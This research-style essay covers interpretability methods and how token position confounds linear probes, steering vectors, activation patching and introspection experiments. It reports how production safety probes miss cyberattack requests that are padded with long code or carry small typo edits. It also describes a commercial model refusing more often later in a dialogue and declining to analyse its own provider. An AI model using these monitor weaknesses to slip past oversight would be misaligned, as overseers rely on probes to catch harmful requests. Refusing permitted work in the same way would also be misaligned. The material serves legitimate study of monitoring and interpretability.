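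## Probes, steering vectors and patching when tokens move

Researchers who study a model's activations mainly use three tools. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input, such as whether a request is harmful, from an activation vector. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the residual stream to change what the model writes. They usually calculate it by subtracting the average activation for one set of prompts from that for another. In activation patching, researchers copy an activation from one run into another and measure how the output changes. All three tools compare activations from different inputs, so a difference in token position can affect the result even if the texts mean the same thing.

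### Channels that follow position

In *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for single coordinates of the residual stream, called channels, whose values rise or fall steadily along a text. They averaged activations over 2,000 random strings of 1,000 tokens to cancel out differences in content. The models they examined had such channels in most layers, and so did a model with no position encoding.

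Yu and colleagues then tested what sets the value of one such channel in Mistral-7B. Subtracting 200 from the position IDs of tokens 400 to 600 had little effect, but preventing those tokens from attending to the first 400 tokens changed the value substantially. Blocking this attention may also have created a new attention sink, which could explain part of the change, but the channel clearly depends little on position IDs. They conclude that the channel follows a token's place under the causal mask. Prefix padding should therefore shift the channel's value, but adding the same offset to every position ID should not.

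The channel also affects what the model attends to. In a list of 50 keys and values, lowering the channel by 0.3 at one entry made the model attend more to that entry than to the first one, whether or not the question was about the altered entry.

Probes can also read a token's place in a list. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, gave small language models lists of 20 boxes, each paired with an object. A linear probe predicted each box's place in the list from the activation at the box's name, where chance accuracy was 5%. It was 94.8% accurate in a model with RoPE in every layer, and 82.7% accurate in a hybrid model that uses RoPE only in its sliding-window layers and has no position encoding in the others. Another probe identified the paired object about 99% of the time in both models, so place was almost as easy to read as content in the RoPE model. If the entries were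 similar in length, the first probe could have used the token's position in the text instead of its rank in the list.

### When a probe learns length

Suppose the harmful prompts in a probe's training set are about 200 tokens long and the harmless ones about 50. A channel that rises with position is then higher at the end of the harmful prompts, so training may give it a positive weight $w_c$. If 150 tokens of neutral padding raise the channel by $\delta$, the probe's score for a harmless prompt rises by $w_c\delta$, and the probe may classify the prompt as harmful even though the request hasn't changed.

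Answer length can cause the same problem. *How Much is Left?* (2026) reports that linear probes can predict how many tokens a model has left to write. If the deceptive answers in a training set are longer than the honest ones, a probe for deception could partly be measuring length.

Length can also cause a probe to make errors because of how the probe combines tokens. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on long prompts made by adding code repositories to a request. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

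| How the probe combines tokens | Attacks missed, short prompts | Attacks missed, long prompts | False alarms, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted mean with learned weights | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| The same, with long prompts in training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest scores in the prompt | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest weighted mean over ten neighbouring tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

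The simplest probe averages a linear score over all $n$ tokens:

$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j.$$

If the 100 tokens of an attack each score 5, the mean is 5. Adding 900,000 tokens of code that each score −1 brings the mean down to about −1, even if the attack's activations stay the same. Taking the highest score avoids this dilution but gives a long prompt more chances to trigger a false alarm. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, a prompt of 900,000 harmless tokens would have a 59% chance of triggering a false alarm.

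These results show that a probe can work well on short prompts and miss almost every attack in long ones. Training on long prompts solved most of the problem but required 22 times the resources. The results don't isolate the effect of position, because the added code has content too.

Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, demonstrates a check for length. The probe read the last prompt token of 444 programming tasks and predicted whether a Qwen model's first attempt would pass the tests. The measure was AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random success above a random failure, so guessing scores 0.5. The probe scored 0.881, while prompt length alone scored 0.657. Di Cicco then removed the part of each channel $h_k$ that a straight-line fit to prompt length $n$ could predict:

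$$\tilde h_k = h_k - (\alpha_k + \beta_k n).$$

A probe trained on what remained still scored 0.842, so length explained only a small part of the result. Three nonlinear models that used only prompt length scored at most 0.657, so a curved relationship with length is unlikely to explain the rest. The adjustment can remove real information, for example if harder problems have longer descriptions.

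Plotting a probe's accuracy against position also helps. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) did this for a probe that identifies the most recent unclosed bracket. Accuracy stayed close to 100% along the sequence and dropped only to 97.1% at the end. A more direct check is to add neutral text before the test prompts, keep the label and the reading token fixed, and see whether the probe's scores change.

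### Which token to read

Many probes read a single token, so reading one a few positions away from the intended token can change the result. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) trained probes to distinguish short-term from long-term options. Each input contained a question and one option in the user's turn, followed by the chat template's tokens that open the assistant's turn. The researchers first read the final token, a newline that was the same in every prompt, and later switched to the last token of the option.

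| Token read | Accuracy of the best probe | Length of the steering vector |
|---|---|---|
| Final newline of the template | about 93% | 2.62 |
| Last token of the option | 99.2% | 30.30 |

Rios-Sialer and colleagues call the earlier vector essentially noise. This seems too strong. Guessing would score 50%, so the newline must have carried a lot of information about the option. The newline's vector may be short partly because the same token has similar activations in every prompt. To judge how well a vector separates two groups, one has to compare its length with how much the activations vary within each group.

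The best token to probe depends on whether the probe is meant to detect what the prompt contains or what the model is about to choose, so the last content token isn't always best. In another part of the study, the model chose between two investments. Its activations for the two choices overlapped heavily at the marker that ends the user's turn, but separated cleanly three tokens later, at the word "assistant".

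Batching can also lead an experimenter to read the wrong token. TransformerLens, a library for inspecting activations, pads on the right by default, according to its reference page *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer*. In a batch of prompts of different lengths, the last index therefore holds a padding token for every prompt except the longest.

Typos are a useful comparison because they can change a token without moving any others. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) replaced a letter with one from a neighbouring key, choosing cases in which the number of tokens stayed the same. In three models, this rotated the activation at the edited token by 43° to 56°. In the Llama model, the effect fell below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens, and it declined similarly in the other two. Prefix padding should have a more lasting effect on positional channels, because every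 later token still has the extra tokens in front of it.

A short-lived change still matters if it occurs where the probe reads. David and colleagues made about three small edits to each message, such as typos and changed punctuation, some of them near the end. At a false alarm rate of 1%, a probe on the last token of the message detected 85.4% of malicious prompts, down from 97.4% without the edits. Adding a short fixed suffix and reading the probe there reduced this drop from 12 percentage points to 0.6. The suffix tokens can attend to the whole message but are a few tokens away from the edits. The suffix runs on a copy of the KV cache, so it doesn't affect the reply to the user.

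To test whether the choice of token affects a result, an experimenter can train a separate probe on each of the last few content tokens and each template token. A result that appears at only one token may depend on the wording or the template.

### Steering vectors and the first token

The first token can distort a steering vector because its activation is so large. The BOS vector that Ruscio and colleagues measured in Llama-3.2-3B was about 600 long, compared with about 42 for a typical token. Suppose an experimenter averages over all tokens, including BOS, in prompts of $n_+$ tokens and $n_-$ tokens, then subtracts one average from the other. If $b$ is the BOS vector, the difference contains the term

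$$b\left(\frac{1}{n_+} - \frac{1}{n_-}\right).$$

With prompts of 20 and 25 tokens, this term has a length of 6. It is unrelated to the topic of the prompts and disappears only when the two sets have the same length.

Including BOS also distorts averages and similarities. In a prompt of 20 tokens, it raises the average length of the token vectors from 42 to about 70. If the content tokens of two prompts have average vectors of length 20, at right angles to each other and to the BOS vector $b$, their cosine similarity is 0. Including BOS raises it to 0.71 when each prompt has 20 tokens, but only to 0.02 when each has 200. Padding can therefore make two prompts look less alike by diluting the BOS vector they share.

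Leaving out the first token may not be enough. Yu and colleagues discarded the first 30 tokens because their values were often hundreds of times larger than normal. *The curious case of the bos token* reports a massive activation only at the first position, but Owen and colleagues also found massive activations on punctuation in other models, so experimenters should check for unusually long vectors in the model they are using.

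Software defaults can also change the first token. TransformerLens puts BOS before text by default, even for most models that didn't have it in training. According to its documentation, this protects the first word of a prompt, which can lose information if it serves as the sink. But a vector calculated with BOS may not match activations from software that leaves it out. The documentation also warns against adding BOS to the second half of a cached prompt, which could create another sink in the middle.

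Adding a steering vector also affects the first token differently. A steering vector of length 30, at right angles to the activation, turns a typical activation of length 42 by 36° but a BOS activation of length 600 by only 3°. Later layers normalize away the length, leaving only this small change in direction, so steering every position has little direct effect on an established attention sink.

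The measured effect of steering can also grow over the course of an output. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) used a classifier to identify which of several steering vectors had been active while a model wrote a text. The classifier's accuracy was close to chance on the earliest tokens and much higher on later ones. The similarity between the text's activations and the steering vector also increased with position. If the first 20 tokens of one output are compared with a whole page of another, a difference in length could therefore look like a difference in steering strength.

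A steering vector may also work partly by changing how much the model writes. *How Much is Left?* found that steering along its length direction controls the length of the answer. If the two sets of examples used to build a steering vector lead to answers of different lengths, the vector may contain some of this direction.

To check whether a steering vector contains positional information, an experimenter can build a second vector that contains only the effect of displacement. The experimenter runs the same prompts with and without neutral text after BOS, records activations at the same content tokens in both runs, and subtracts one average from the other. If the two vectors are similar, the steering vector probably contains positional information. Adding the displacement vector to the model's activations then shows whether that information affects the model's behaviour. Using prompts of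 matched length and leaving the attention sink out of the average should give a cleaner steering vector.

### Patching between runs of unequal length

Activation patching starts with two prompts that lead to different answers, a clean one and a corrupted one. Researchers run the corrupted prompt, insert an activation from the clean run and measure how far the output moves towards the clean answer. Rios-Sialer and colleagues use the measure

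$$\text{recovery} = \frac{y_{\text{patched}} - y_{\text{corrupted}}}{y_{\text{clean}} - y_{\text{corrupted}}},$$

where $y$ is the difference between the scores of the two answers. A value of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean result.

If two prompts differ in length, the same position can refer to different words. The time limits in the investment prompts took up different numbers of tokens, so Rios-Sialer and colleagues aligned the headings and interpolated the positions between them. If a section occupies positions 20 to 30 in one prompt and 20 to 35 in the other, position 24 maps to position 26. This keeps the patch within the right section but doesn't guarantee that it reaches the corresponding word. They obtained only 71 pairs with a valid alignment and a clear enough difference between the answers from 4,588 prompts. In a separate experiment,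 they avoided this problem by making every prompt 34 tokens long.

Aligning the words is not enough when patching a KV cache in a RoPE model. Software commonly stores keys after rotating them, so a key copied from position $n$ to position $n'$ keeps its old rotation. For a query at position $m$, the dot product is

$$q^\top R(n-m)\,k \quad\text{instead of}\quad q^\top R(n'-m)\,k.$$

The query's dot product with the copied key is therefore computed as if the key were still at position $n$. In the earlier example with one coordinate pair, suppose an experimenter copies a key from position 3 to position 6 and the query is at position 8. The dot product should be −0.416, for a distance of 2, but the old rotation gives 0.284, for a distance of 5. Multiplying the key by $R(n'-n)$ before inserting it corrects the error, and values need no correction.

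A small mismatch may do little harm on average, as Han and Ji's random offsets suggest. But a head that attends specifically to the previous token could be much more sensitive, and patching studies often concern individual heads.

Patching the residual stream before the model computes its keys avoids the old rotation, because the model then applies the target's position ID. But the patch can still carry positional information. Enouen and Galhotra patched activations between prompts that asked which box held an object. They designed each pair so that if the patch carried the queried object's place in the list, the model would name the box at that place in the target prompt. If the patch carried the object or the answer itself, the model would name a different box.

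In all 13 instruction-tuned RoPE models, place was the most common explanation. In Qwen2.5-72B, it accounted for 65% of the answers that fitted one of the three explanations. In nine models that vary their position encoding between layers, the object or the answer itself was the most common explanation. An experimenter who assumed that a patch carried only the meaning of "hat" could therefore misread the result, especially in a RoPE model.

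Differences in length also make it harder to combine results from many prompts. In circuit discovery, researchers look for the smallest set of components and connections that performs a task. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes two problems with summing a connection's importance scores over all positions. An important connection that scores 100, −60 and −40 at three positions totals zero, so it looks irrelevant. A connection that scores 10 at each of 12 positions totals 120, so it ranks above one that scores 100 at a single position.

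In GPT-2, 17.1% of the top 1% of connections changed depending on whether positive and negative scores could cancel across positions, compared with only 3.9% when the data sample changed. Haklay and colleagues therefore score positions separately and label parts of the text by their role. In a set of sentences about how long events lasted, "war" and "Black Plague" are both labelled as the subject, even though they may differ in token count. The method adds up the scores within each labelled part, so they can still cancel there. The labels also don't correct the rotations of keys copied between prompts.

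An experimenter can test a patching setup for positional effects by using the same prompt as donor and target, and inserting neutral text after BOS in the donor run only. The content tokens are identical, so a patch that carried only their meaning would leave the output unchanged. A change above the noise floor means the patch also carries position or traces of the neutral text. Trying several neutral texts helps distinguish these explanations. For a cache patch, repeating the test with the keys rotated to match their target positions shows how much of the change came from the donor rotations.

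## Can a positional edit isolate a model's internal state?

Moving tokens changes a model's activations, and sometimes its answer, while the words of the task stay the same. In one sense, every answer depends on the model's internal state, because a model computes its output from its activations. Whether a positional edit can show anything more specific depends on what "state" means.

### Three meanings of state-dependence

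A model's behaviour can depend on where text appears in its context. For example, a chat model might refuse a request in the first turn and comply with the same request in the fortieth. An outsider can test for this by comparing inputs and outputs, without access to the model's activations.

A model's behaviour can depend on computation stored at earlier tokens, in the keys and values of the KV cache. To show that a particular part of the cache matters, an experimenter has to change that part while keeping the text the same, as in the cache transplants at filler positions.

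Behaviour can also depend on an internal condition that the model might detect or report, such as uncertainty about an answer or interference with its activations. This is a much stronger claim because the condition has to cause the report, and the model must not be inferring the condition from the text.

Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. A model that complies in the fortieth turn may be responding to the content of the first 39 turns, and there may be no special condition for it to detect.

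In ordinary use, state and text can't vary independently. Rounding aside, the tokens $t$, the position IDs $p$, the mask $M$ and the weights $\theta$ determine every activation:

$$h = F(t, p, M; \theta).$$

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that activations can't contain information about a text that the text itself lacks. They can, however, contain information about how a particular model processed it. The same applies to the KV cache. According to *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026), software can discard the cache and recompute the keys and values from saved residual stream vectors without changing any output tokens.

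An experimenter can get a different state from the same task text only by changing one of the inputs to $F$ or overwriting activations directly. Every positional edit changes $t$, $p$ or $M$, and therefore some part of the state. Even a uniform offset in a RoPE model changes the rotated keys, although in exact arithmetic the residual stream stays the same. A change in activations is therefore no evidence that the edit produced a condition of special interest.

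### The argument and its premises

The case for using a positional edit as a test of internal state runs as follows:

1. The edit leaves the content unchanged.
2. The edit alters only the factor that the experimenter wants to test.
3. The output changes by more than the noise floor.
4. The output therefore depends on that factor.

Padding often breaks the first premise because it has content of its own. For example, padding with English prose damaged one Korean model.

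The second premise is the hardest to satisfy. A masked gap damaged retrieval far more than visible neutral text of the same length did, even though the gap seems to alter only distance.

As for the third, noise alone can produce a false result, because turning prefix caching on or off can change many output texts.

Even a real change in the output may not come from the part of the model's internal state the experimenter had in mind. For example, filler tokens after a multiplication problem helped one model even when those tokens could not attend to the problem.

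The premises are also hard to meet together. In a RoPE model, a uniform offset comes closest to meeting the first two, but the algebra means it can meet the third only through rounding. Edits that do change the output add tokens, hide tokens or alter distances, and any of these could explain the change instead. In a model with learned position vectors, a uniform offset can meet all three premises. It then shows that the output depends on the position numbers, but not that it depends on something like caution or suspicion.

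### When nothing changes

A model's internal state may matter even when a positional edit leaves the output unchanged. Shifting every position by the same amount doesn't change a RoPE model's output because the rotations cancel, whatever the model uses its activations for. An edit may also have no effect because the model has the same information elsewhere.

In *Probing the Prompt KV Cache*, for example, Bannihatti Kumar, Arivazhagan and colleagues (2026) gave chat models mathematics and programming problems, and replaced the prompt's keys and values in the upper layers before or during the answer. In one condition, the new keys and values came from a prompt with the same length and chat template, but with the letter "a" repeated in place of the problem. In another, they were all zero.

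On 100 grade-school mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B solved 90% with its own cache. When the researchers replaced the cache in the top six of its 36 layers before the answer began, it solved 88% with the neutral replacement and 48% with zeros. Replacing the cache in the top nine layers with zeros reduced accuracy to 1%. With the neutral replacement, accuracy was 87% if the model had first written 25 tokens using its own cache. With zeros, the model had to write about 170 tokens first to reach that accuracy, and more than half of the answers would normally be finished by then.

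The neutral replacement suggests that the model's top six layers mostly need something that resembles a prompt. An experimenter who used only zeros would conclude instead that these layers need the stored problem itself. But zeros also disturb the attention weights, as zero-vector pads do, and erase the attention sink. The neutral prompt probably preserves the sink, because it starts with the same template tokens.

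The answer may still depend on the stored problem, even at 88% accuracy. The lower 30 layers still held the problem, and accuracy collapsed when the replacement began in the lowest layers. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues also note that they can't tell from their neutral prompt which feature of the original matters. The neutral prompt preserves length, position, role markers and template tokens together, so the experiment can't separate the effect of position from that of the others.

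### Changing activations while the text stays fixed

A more direct way to test for dependence on internal state is to change the activations and leave the tokens, position IDs and mask alone. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with concept injection, a form of steering. To get a vector for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded a model's activations on a prompt asking about dust and subtracted the average activations for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts", asked whether it detected one, and added the vector to the residual stream while the model read and answered the question.

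When a concept vector was injected at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the right concept in about 20% of trials. Without an injection, the production models made no false reports in 100 trials. Lindsey also checked whether the vectors simply made "yes" more likely, but they didn't increase Opus 4.1's "yes" answers to unrelated questions whose normal answer was "no". Random vectors had to be much longer than concept vectors to have any effect, and even then the model reported only 9 of 100.

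Lindsey proposes four criteria for introspective awareness. The model's report of its internal state must be accurate. It must also be grounded, meaning that a different state would have led to a different report. The state must influence the report internally, so that the model isn't inferring its state from words it has already written. The model must also represent that it is in that state, not just be more likely to produce a related word. Lindsey had no direct evidence that models met this last criterion. Concept injection tests grounding well because the experimenter knows what changed. A positional edit is a much weaker test of grounding because nobody knows in advance which internal state, if any, a few thousand extra positions should produce.

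Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing stored computation. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to write it. Opus 4.1 usually called it an accident, but it accepted the word as intentional more often when Lindsey injected a "bread" vector into the activations before that reply. The transcript was the same in both cases, so the different answer must come from the altered activations.

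In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) separated the injection from the question more strictly. They steered layers 21 to 42 of a 64-layer, 32-billion-parameter Qwen model while it processed a fixed opening exchange, and stored the resulting key-value (KV) cache. They then removed the steering vector and asked the model whether an injection had taken place. Any effect had to come through the cache, because they had not directly altered the text or the processing of the question.

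The result depended strongly on the prompt. With no background document, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. With a document explaining how a model might have access to its earlier states, the injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. The document also made the prompt longer, but meaningless Latin-like text with the same number of tokens had only a minor effect with the same question, so length can't explain the rise to 39.9%.

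However, the meaningless text used to control for length also had an effect. When the question was vaguer, about whether some concept seemed especially salient, the text raised balanced accuracy from 68% to 84%, more than any other document did. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy with and without an injection, so guessing scores 50%.) The text was part of the steered exchange, so adding it also added thousands of stored values that carried the injected vector. That may explain part of the gain, although in any experiment with neutral text, the text itself may have an effect.

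Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found why an unchanged answer can hide a change inside the model. Under the logit lens, injected and ordinary runs differed most at layers 58 to 62, and the last few layers greatly weakened the difference. Someone who saw only the rise from 0.2% to 0.3% would have concluded that the injection barely changed the model's internal state.

### Locating the change

An injection may shift a model's scores for "yes" and "no" whatever the question is, so careful wording can't make yes-or-no questions reliable. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) measured this shift in Llama-3.1-8B. At the earliest layer and the highest strength, an injection raised the score of "yes" relative to "no" by 3.19 when the question was about injected thoughts, and by 3.22 when the question was whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across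 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999, and apparent detection in this model was entirely due to the general shift.

They therefore used a task in which such a shift wouldn't be enough to produce the right answer. The prompt listed ten sentences, an injection altered the activations at one of them, and the model had to name the altered sentence. Each trial kept the same sentences while the injection moved through all ten positions, so neither a preference for a particular number nor the wording of a sentence could produce a high score. Llama identified the right sentence in up to 88% of cases, compared with 10% for guessing.

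In a second task, the researchers injected a vector into two sentences at different strengths, asked the model which injection was stronger, and then swapped the strengths. Accuracy reached 83%, compared with 50% for guessing. Both abilities fell to chance when the injection was made in later layers. Injecting a vector in an early layer is in some ways closer to altering the input than a late stage of the model's reasoning.

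In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) altered one of ten candidate tokens, or none, and added "none" as an answer option. They read the answer from the first output token, before the model could use its own words as evidence. They labelled the places with digits, letters or number words, in normal or random order. Random order prevents the model from relying on a fixed link between, say, the third place and the label "3". The table averages results across the three kinds of label.

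| Model | Correct place, ordered labels | Correct place, shuffled labels | Correct "none", ordered labels | Correct "none", shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 59% | 50% | 93% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58% | 31% | 87% | 39% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 79% | 53% | 97% | 79% |

Even with shuffled labels, every model identified the altered place far more often than the 10% expected from guessing. But Llama's accuracy fell by almost half, so the ordered labels had helped it considerably. With shuffled digits, it also named a place in 87% of the trials with no alteration. It could therefore often locate an alteration, but it could not reliably determine whether there was one.

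Zou and colleagues ruled out two simpler explanations. Accuracy was below chance with random vectors of the same length, so the size of the disturbance alone didn't explain the models' success. Accuracy was also low when a candidate token was replaced with the concept's name and nothing was injected, so the models weren't just pointing to the word that stood out. The figures come from favourable conditions, because the researchers chose the best layer and strength for each model and kept the 300 concepts that worked best in calibration.

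The researchers also traced part of the mechanism to a group of 32 attention heads in the middle layers, which influenced whether the model named any place at all, and one or two heads in a later layer, which helped select which place. When the researchers redirected the attention of those later heads to another place, the model usually named that place instead. This is stronger evidence than the accuracies alone because it links the answer to specific components.

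How much a correct location reveals is a separate question. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 3, which has released versions from throughout its training. They altered one of nine sentences with a vector four times as long as a typical activation. They then used a linear probe to try to identify the altered sentence from the activation at the position where the model would answer.

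| Stage of the 32-billion-parameter model | Linear probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.2% | not reported |
| After 8.4 billion training tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Guessing would give 11.1%, so early in training the model's answers were no better than chance, even though the location was almost perfectly readable. Even a network with random weights carried some of the information. In a separate test with random networks and a stronger injection, a probe could still identify the sentence 21.5% of the time after 256 further tokens, compared with 10.9% without an injection.

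A large disturbance thus leaves traces that attention carries to later tokens, with or without training. A model that learns to detect these traces has gained a real ability, but it may be no better at reporting why it refused a request. The result also shows again that a wrong answer is weak evidence that the information is missing. When the injection was moved from layer 0 to layer 6, the released model's accuracy dropped from 89.6% to 37.7%.

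### Detecting an anomaly without knowing what it is

A model may detect that something is unusual without having access to what changed. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two large open models. Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 53.9% of coherent answers, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 13.9%. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". When the researchers stopped the injection before the answer began, correct naming dropped sharply. They conclude that the model detects a disturbance and then makes up its content, helped by any influence the injection has on its word choice.

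The control questions are a good model for other experiments because they closely resemble the main question. With an injection that gave strong results on the main question, Qwen also agreed 29% of the time that it could feel that it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than the rate for the main question at that layer, so they don't fully explain that result. At many other layers, however, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself, a bias that a control question about breathing underwater would not have revealed.

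Singh and colleagues go further and argue that detecting an anomaly can pass for introspection. In Lindsey's design, the model only has to distinguish an injection from nothing unusual, so it could succeed by noticing anything odd, including something odd in the prompt. To separate anomaly detection from introspection, Singh and colleagues added matched trials that left the activations alone and changed the prompt instead, for example by telling the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept and had to bring it into everything.

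With only two answers available, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-27B reproduced the main finding. They made few false reports when nothing had happened and detected a fair number of the injections, but they also classified many manipulated prompts as injections. When the researchers added a third answer for manipulated prompts, neither model could tell the two interventions apart. Llama was near chance and favoured "injection", while Gemma mostly answered that nothing had happened. Qwen2.5-72B rarely reported either intervention.

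This is good evidence that a model can succeed with two options without access specific to internal states, but weaker evidence that the models lack such access. In the manipulated trials, the prompt contains the explanation, so a model could answer correctly just by reading it. A model that still fails may not have understood the task, in which case its failure with injections is not very informative.

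The dispute is partly about how to define "introspection". Singh and colleagues reserve the term for a separate process that monitors the model's ordinary processing, and they argue that answers alone can never establish that such a process exists. Zou and colleagues apply Lindsey's criteria, under which detecting a disturbance counts as introspection if the disturbance is internal and causes the report in the right way. They disagree over whether the model monitors its own condition, but neither view casts doubt on the simpler finding that altered activations can change an answer when the text is fixed.

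The same critique applies even more strongly to positional edits. A masked gap or a row of untrained padding tokens gives the model an input unlike anything in training. The model could then report that something feels unusual without having examined its own state.

### Refusals in one long dialogue

The phrase "state-dependent" can also describe behaviour without referring to activations. Lee (2025), in *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models*, analysed a single Korean dialogue of 86 turns with an unnamed commercial model. Lee classified each turn as normal performance, a refusal that claims incapacity, or commentary by the model on its own role and rules. Normal performance dominated until about turn 30, after which refusals and commentary became more frequent. The model analysed other companies but often declined to analyse its own provider.

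Lee interprets the trend as a "state bias" that builds up as the conversation continues, but explicitly makes no claim about internal mechanisms. The states are categories of observed responses. In Lee's mathematical model, refusal becomes more likely as "alignment pressure" rises above "competence". Lee describes both quantities as aids to interpretation that need not match anything inside the system.

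The dialogue can't show that refusals depended on position in the conversation. Questions about the provider and its policies accumulated in the later turns, so topic changed along with position. The user also pressed the model on its contradictions, and its earlier refusals remained in the text for it to build on. Lee chose the dialogue because it contained this pattern of refusals, so the pattern's frequency there is little evidence about other conversations. Fitting the mathematical model adds no independent support, because Lee set its smoothing so that the predicted probability of commentary averaged about 0.5 in the turns labelled as commentary, then took values near 0.5 as a sign that the language model was in transition between regimes.

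To test the effect of position, a researcher would have to ask the same question early and late in the context, with the same kind of text around it.

### A test of whether refusals depend on place

Suppose an experimenter has an open-weight chat model that uses RoPE and puts BOS first. The test set contains harmless questions with known answers and 400 borderline requests, about half of which the model refuses when they appear in a short prompt. The experimenter also has five neutral texts of exactly 4,000 tokens each, on subjects such as soil and railway history, none of which mentions rules, danger or AI.

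Every prompt starts with the same BOS token and system prompt. The request and any neutral text go in a single user message, so the template markers are the same in every run. That message always ends with the same instruction to answer the request. The experimenter uses greedy decoding, and whoever judges whether an answer is a refusal doesn't know which run it came from.

| Run | Neutral text before the request | Neutral text after the request | Other change |
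|---|---|---|---|
| Short | none | none | none |
| Repeated baseline | none | none | different batch size |
| Placebo | none | none | 4,000 added to every position ID |
| Before | 4,000 tokens | none | none |
| After | none | 4,000 tokens | none |
| Both | 4,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | none |

Repeating the baseline at a second batch size estimates how much results vary from rounding error alone, which an identical rerun could miss. Longer inputs can produce different rounding errors, so the experimenter should also repeat one of the long runs at a second batch size.

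The placebo raises the position IDs by the same amount as the neutral text does. It has to shift BOS and every token the model generates. In a model with learned position vectors, this shift would be a real intervention, so it couldn't serve as a placebo.

Each request appears with every neutral text and in every place. In runs with text on both sides of the request, each pair of texts appears in both orders. This counterbalancing prevents an unusually alarming request or a distracting text from appearing more often in one place than another.

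The request comes 4,000 tokens later in "before" than in the short run, and 4,000 tokens later in "both" than in "after". Within each pair, its distance from the answer is the same. "Before" and "after" have the same length and the same tokens, but they differ in both the number of tokens in front of the request and its distance from the answer.

The experimenter should measure the overall refusal rate and count the changes in each direction. Suppose a different batch size turns 14 refusals into answers and 12 answers into refusals. The refusal rate falls by 2 in 400, or half a point, even though 26 outcomes changed. Now suppose one neutral text before the request turns 40 refusals into answers and 20 answers into refusals, which lowers the rate by 5 points. If each of the 60 changes were equally likely to go either way, the net change would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{60}$, or about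 7.7. A net change of 20 is 2.6 standard deviations, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The result for each text matters too, because an average drop of 5 points could mean that all five texts lower the rate by 5 points, or that one lowers it by 25 and the others do nothing. Only the first case would suggest an effect of position.

| Pattern of results | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The placebo changes far more answers than the batch size does | An error in the code, such as an offset that leaves out BOS |
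| No run differs from the short one by more than the noise | Any effect of place is too small to detect with these requests and texts |
| One neutral text changes the refusal rate and the others don't | The content of that text |
| All five texts change the rate similarly when placed before the request, and the placebo doesn't | The visible tokens in front of the request, whatever they are about |
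| All five texts change the rate only when placed after the request | The distance to the answer, or computation at the tokens in between |
| Refusals change and accuracy on harmless questions falls | A general loss of ability that also affects refusals |

If the placebo has a surprisingly large effect, repeating the test in 32-bit precision should help show whether rounding or a mistake in the position IDs caused it.

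A null result would also not rule out a difference of less than 4 points, which the design would often miss with about 60 changed outcomes per comparison. It would provide no evidence about hostile or emotional conversations, where the content of the earlier text may matter.

If all five texts have a similar effect before the request, then putting 4,000 tokens of unrelated text there changes how often the model refuses. The higher position numbers can't be the cause, because the placebo had them too. But we can't tell from this result whether the cause is diluted attention or a change in how the model represents the request, and we can't conclude that the model has become more or less cautious.

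A cache transplant could test whether the request's stored keys and values carry the effect. The experimenter would take them from the "before" run, rotate the keys back by 4,000 positions, and insert both at the same tokens in the short run, leaving that run's text and position IDs unchanged. If the short run's refusal rate moved towards that of the "before" run, the stored vectors would carry at least part of the effect. A transplant from another short run should not change the refusal rate. Transplants from "before" runs with different neutral texts would show whether the effect depends on traces of a particular subject.

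Testing whether the model can detect such a condition would take another experiment. The experimenter could ask the model which of several requests had been processed after neutral text, using transplants to keep the visible prompt the same each time. The transplanted request would have to appear in every position in the list across trials, with shuffled labels and some trials without a transplant. Even a high score might mean only that the model could find the entry with unusual activations.
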